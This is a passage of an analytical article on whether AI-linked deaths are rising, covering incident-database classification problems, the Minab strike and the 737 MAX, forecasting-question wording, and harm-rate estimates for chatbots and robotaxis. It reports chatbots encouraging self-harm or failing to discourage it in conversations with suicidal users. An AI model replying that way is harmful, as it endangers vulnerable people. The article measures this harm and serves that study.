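The articles attached to the entry suggest how this happened. The software had grouped six Italian news stories, most of them about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. It classed three as hazards, two as background information and one, which discussed the deaths in Minab, as an incident. The title and summary apparently came from that story, and the label and explanation from the stories about the dispute. The AIM's voting rule worked as intended, but the articles it was applied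 to weren't all about the same event.

Filtering out hazards to get a cleaner count of deaths would therefore have removed this entry. A second entry, OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War*, classes the school bombing as an incident, but its summary mentions "significant civilian casualties" without giving a number. Someone searching for incidents with at least 100 deaths could find that entry without realising that it qualified.

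### Has AI already been involved in 100 deaths?

Whether the records show an increase in deadly AI failures depends on what counts as AI, what counts as one event, how much the AI has to contribute to the deaths, and whether military strikes are included.

Each 737 MAX crash killed more than 100 people, so counting the crashes separately or together changes the number of qualifying events but not whether one occurred. This choice would matter a great deal if the threshold were 200 deaths. The missiles that hit the school in Minab struck within a short time on the same morning, and both Airwars and the AIID treat the attack as one event.

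Neither the 737 MAX nor Minab is currently a clear example of an AI system causing at least 100 deaths. Investigators found that the 737 MAX's software brought the plane down, but that software probably wasn't AI in the modern sense. In the Minab case, Maven clearly includes AI, but nobody has publicly established that the deaths depended on it.

Military strikes are also hard to classify. The US meant to hit the building and did, so the strike itself wasn't an "AI failure" if that means a machine did something its operators didn't want. But the reported mistake was misidentifying the building, and a system that recommends a school as a military target has made a bad recommendation, even if the error began in its data. It seems reasonable to count such cases as failures of a system that includes both people and AI, but it would be misleading to count them as evidence that AI is escaping human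 control.

People who write forecasting questions have to settle these points in advance, because the wording determines which events count as a "yes". Here is how four invented wordings would apply, each narrower than the one before:

| An event with at least 100 deaths in which... | 737 MAX | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| an automated system is reportedly involved | Yes | Yes |
| a machine-learning system is reportedly involved | Probably not | Yes |
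| people died who would have lived without a machine-learning system | Probably not | Unresolved |
| the same applies, excluding military action | Probably not | No |

Under the first wording, the answer became "yes" in 2018, years before chatbots became popular. Under the second, it would have become "yes" within weeks of the Minab strike, based on news reports. Under the third, the answer might depend on an investigation that the Pentagon has not yet published, and even a full account of the targeting process might not show what officers would have done without Maven.

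## Harm compared with how much AI is used

Neither database records how much AI is used. Finding out whether AI is becoming more dangerous, and not just more widely used, therefore requires calculating a harm rate from other data.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to compare several kinds of harm with how much AI is used. Two are relevant to deaths: chatbot conversations about suicide, where nearly every number is an estimate, and driverless cars, where a US regulator requires companies to report their crashes.

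### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

The chatbot question was about conversations in which people in the US sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. How many of these conversations included a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and how did that number change from 2024 to 2025?

The recorded increase in the same harm from 2024 to 2025 was threefold, almost tenfold or at least 5,000-fold, depending on the incident database and how carefully someone cleaned it. The AIM had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers cleaned them, as described earlier, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AIID's two matches for 2024 were both individual suicides, while its 12 matches for 2025 had a combined harm count of between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that count came from two composite reports, one about an OpenAI statement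 on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and one about chatbot characters that seemed to promote suicide and other harms.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore built an estimate from other data:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, roughly 18% of them in the US. The researchers scaled this up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. That gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
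2. **Relevant conversations.** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to every chatbot and every week.
3. **Bad replies.** OpenAI had also compared how often its models gave "undesired" replies in such conversations. From this the researchers took a failure rate of 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 came out, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated it.

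| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | about 4 million | about 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply | about 2.4 million | about 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm rate | about 60% | about 33% | × 0.55 |

The rate fell by almost half while the total rose by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", which means that use is growing but each use does less harm. They would call it "escalating" if harm per use were rising while use grew or held steady.

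To test the result, they assumed that each harm figure could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values from those ranges many times and classified each draw. Because the draws disagreed about the direction of the trend, they moved some of the probability to "unclassifiable". The final probabilities were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

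The percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because the error factors are rough guesses. If the harm figures could be off by a factor of three, the same formulas give about 39% for mitigating and 49% for unclassifiable. Mitigating is still much more likely than escalating, but unclassifiable becomes the most likely result.

#### How much depends on OpenAI

The number of users hardly affects the harm rate, although it looks like the least certain input. The researchers calculated bad replies as a percentage of relevant conversations, so an error in the number of conversations mostly cancels out. The rate depends mainly on OpenAI's assessment of its own models, weighted by how much people used chatbots each month. The fall from 60% to 33% is therefore only as reliable as OpenAI's grading, and it can't serve as an independent check on whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

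OpenAI's scores also come from conversations it called "challenging". If its models did better in ordinary ones, the estimate of 4 million is too high, although the downward trend could still be right.

Applying the scores to other companies' chatbots is less certain. OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, and as of May 2026 Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini. Even on the fairly pessimistic assumption that other chatbots handled a third of conversations in 2025 and didn't improve at all, the overall rate would still have fallen, to about 42% instead of 33%. The rate might not have fallen for teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile suicide cases. Many teenagers use character chatbots, which tend to agree with users rather than challenge them.

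The yearly totals also don't show a spike in mid-2025. Based on the study's own inputs, chatbots gave about 31,000 bad replies a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and about 29,000 in December 2025. Total harm rose in 2025 as a whole, but that description was badly out of date by December, when the weekly number was back to about its January 2024 level despite seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

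#### Replies are not deaths

None of these numbers is a count of deaths. The study counts a reply that failed to discourage self-harm the same as one that encouraged it, and it doesn't estimate how often either leads to an injury or a suicide. The three AIM cases left for 2025 after cleaning involved four people, compared with an estimated 4 million bad replies. The true number of people was surely higher, but the gap is so wide that a trend in bad replies is very weak evidence of a trend in deaths.

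The two could even move in opposite directions. Many of the people who died had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages, and models tend to behave worse as a conversation gets longer. An update could greatly improve the average reply but do little for someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for months. The estimate also doesn't subtract the people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, as a full account of the harm would.

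### Driverless cars

Data on automated driving come much closer to providing a real harm rate. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports of injury or property damage for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and estimated that driverless cars covered about 57 million and 187 million miles in those years. Reports nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Their method gave a 91% probability that the trend was "mitigating".

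Some of that fall may come from a change in reporting rules. Companies had to report even minor crashes until an amendment took effect in 2025, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The rate could therefore have dropped that year without any improvement in the driving. IIHS also notes that companies have to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, volunteers its driverless mileage, so mileage figures for every other company are guesses.

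Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The human figure leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and includes an allowance for injury crashes never reported to the police. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

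This is a company's assessment of its own product, but IIHS independently reached a similar result. Its researchers studied roughly the first 50 million miles Waymo's cars drove without a driver, and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. They found 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. Austin had a 4% increase, based on a small sample.

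Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed reports of 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

#### Why three deaths can't settle it

Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes and says it hasn't driven far enough for one to be statistically meaningful. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) gives the most recent count, two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, and notes that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. In one, a speeding Tesla hit a line of cars in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit him. The Understanding AI review, which runs to mid-March 2026, mentions no further deaths.

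How many deaths would human drivers have caused over Waymo's full distance? NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles:

2.713 × 1.10 ≈ 3.0 deaths

Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that the US road death rate fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the figure would be 2.8.

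With so few deaths expected, the actual count depends mostly on chance. Over the same distance, a fleet with the national average death rate would have at most one death about 20% of the time and five or more about 18% of the time. Exactly two deaths would be almost as likely for that fleet (22%) as for one with half the death rate (25%).

A trend is even harder to establish, because those few deaths are divided between years. At the national death rate per mile, the estimated mileage of all US driverless cars would produce 0.6 deaths in 2024 and 2.1 in 2025. An incident database could easily show none in the first year and two in the second even if no car had become more dangerous.

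Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo has had more deaths per mile than the average American driver. Waymo has had two deaths in 127 million miles, and a fleet with average risk would have at least two over that distance about 40% of the time. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's total includes every fatal crash its cars were involved in. Raifman agrees that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles for clear conclusions.

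A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026) points out in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that a third of the evidence was the San Francisco crash, in which the Waymo was stopped at a red light. Without that crash, the ratio would be about 1.

The figure of three expected deaths is rough because the national rate isn't matched to Waymo's roads. The national rate covers freeways, rural highways and late-night drunk driving, whereas Waymo has mostly driven on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Lower speeds should make deaths rarer, but city streets have more pedestrians, so the expected number for human drivers on the same streets could be above or below three. Waymo advises against using a national average.

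Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that clear comparisons would take around 2 billion miles of driving. At the national rate, 22 deaths would be expected over that distance, enough for a large difference to stand out. He also argues that deaths per person matter more than deaths per mile, since robotaxis could lead people to travel more by car, and total deaths could then rise even if each trip became safer.

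Chinese companies could add a lot of evidence if their crash data were public. Apollo Go, one of the largest, said in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. But Understanding AI reports that the Chinese government releases no crash data, so harm per mile can't be calculated from public figures.

### What mandatory reporting would add

Three laws extend compulsory reporting beyond cars. Mengesha and colleagues described their scope as of May 2026:

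| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | The state, with no duty to publish |
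| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as California | The state, with no duty to publish |

New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so as of December 2026 it had not yet produced any reports.

The EU's rules would probably help most with deaths that journalists never hear about. A hospital that has to report a serious incident can't keep quiet about it, which removes one of the obstacles to recording the harm. But the reports lead to individual investigations, not a public count. Mengesha and colleagues also complain that the Act's definition of "serious" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

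The two state laws would add much less to a count of deaths. As signed in September 2025, SB 53 treated a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot falls far below that threshold, as does a fatal car crash. Separate deaths like these can't be added together to reach it, because each is its own incident. The laws seem better suited to detecting a single disaster early than to tracking deaths that happen one at a time.

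None of these reporting duties provides data on how much AI is used, so a regulator could receive every serious incident report in Europe and still not know whether harm had grown faster than use. The EU Act separately requires companies to monitor their high-risk systems after release, and its code of practice includes a similar provision for the largest general-purpose models. This monitoring could produce usage data, but neither text specifies how to analyse it. Mengesha and colleagues don't expect current or planned rules to add much to the public incident data.

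NHTSA publishes crash reports, but they don't include miles driven. Requiring companies to report mileage would be a small change, and it would let people calculate a crash rate for every robotaxi company instead of only one company. For chatbots, the equivalent would be a yearly count of conversations about suicide, plus a sample of replies graded by someone outside the company using the same standard each time. OpenAI's October 2025 figures came fairly close to this, but OpenAI chose what to measure and did the grading itself.
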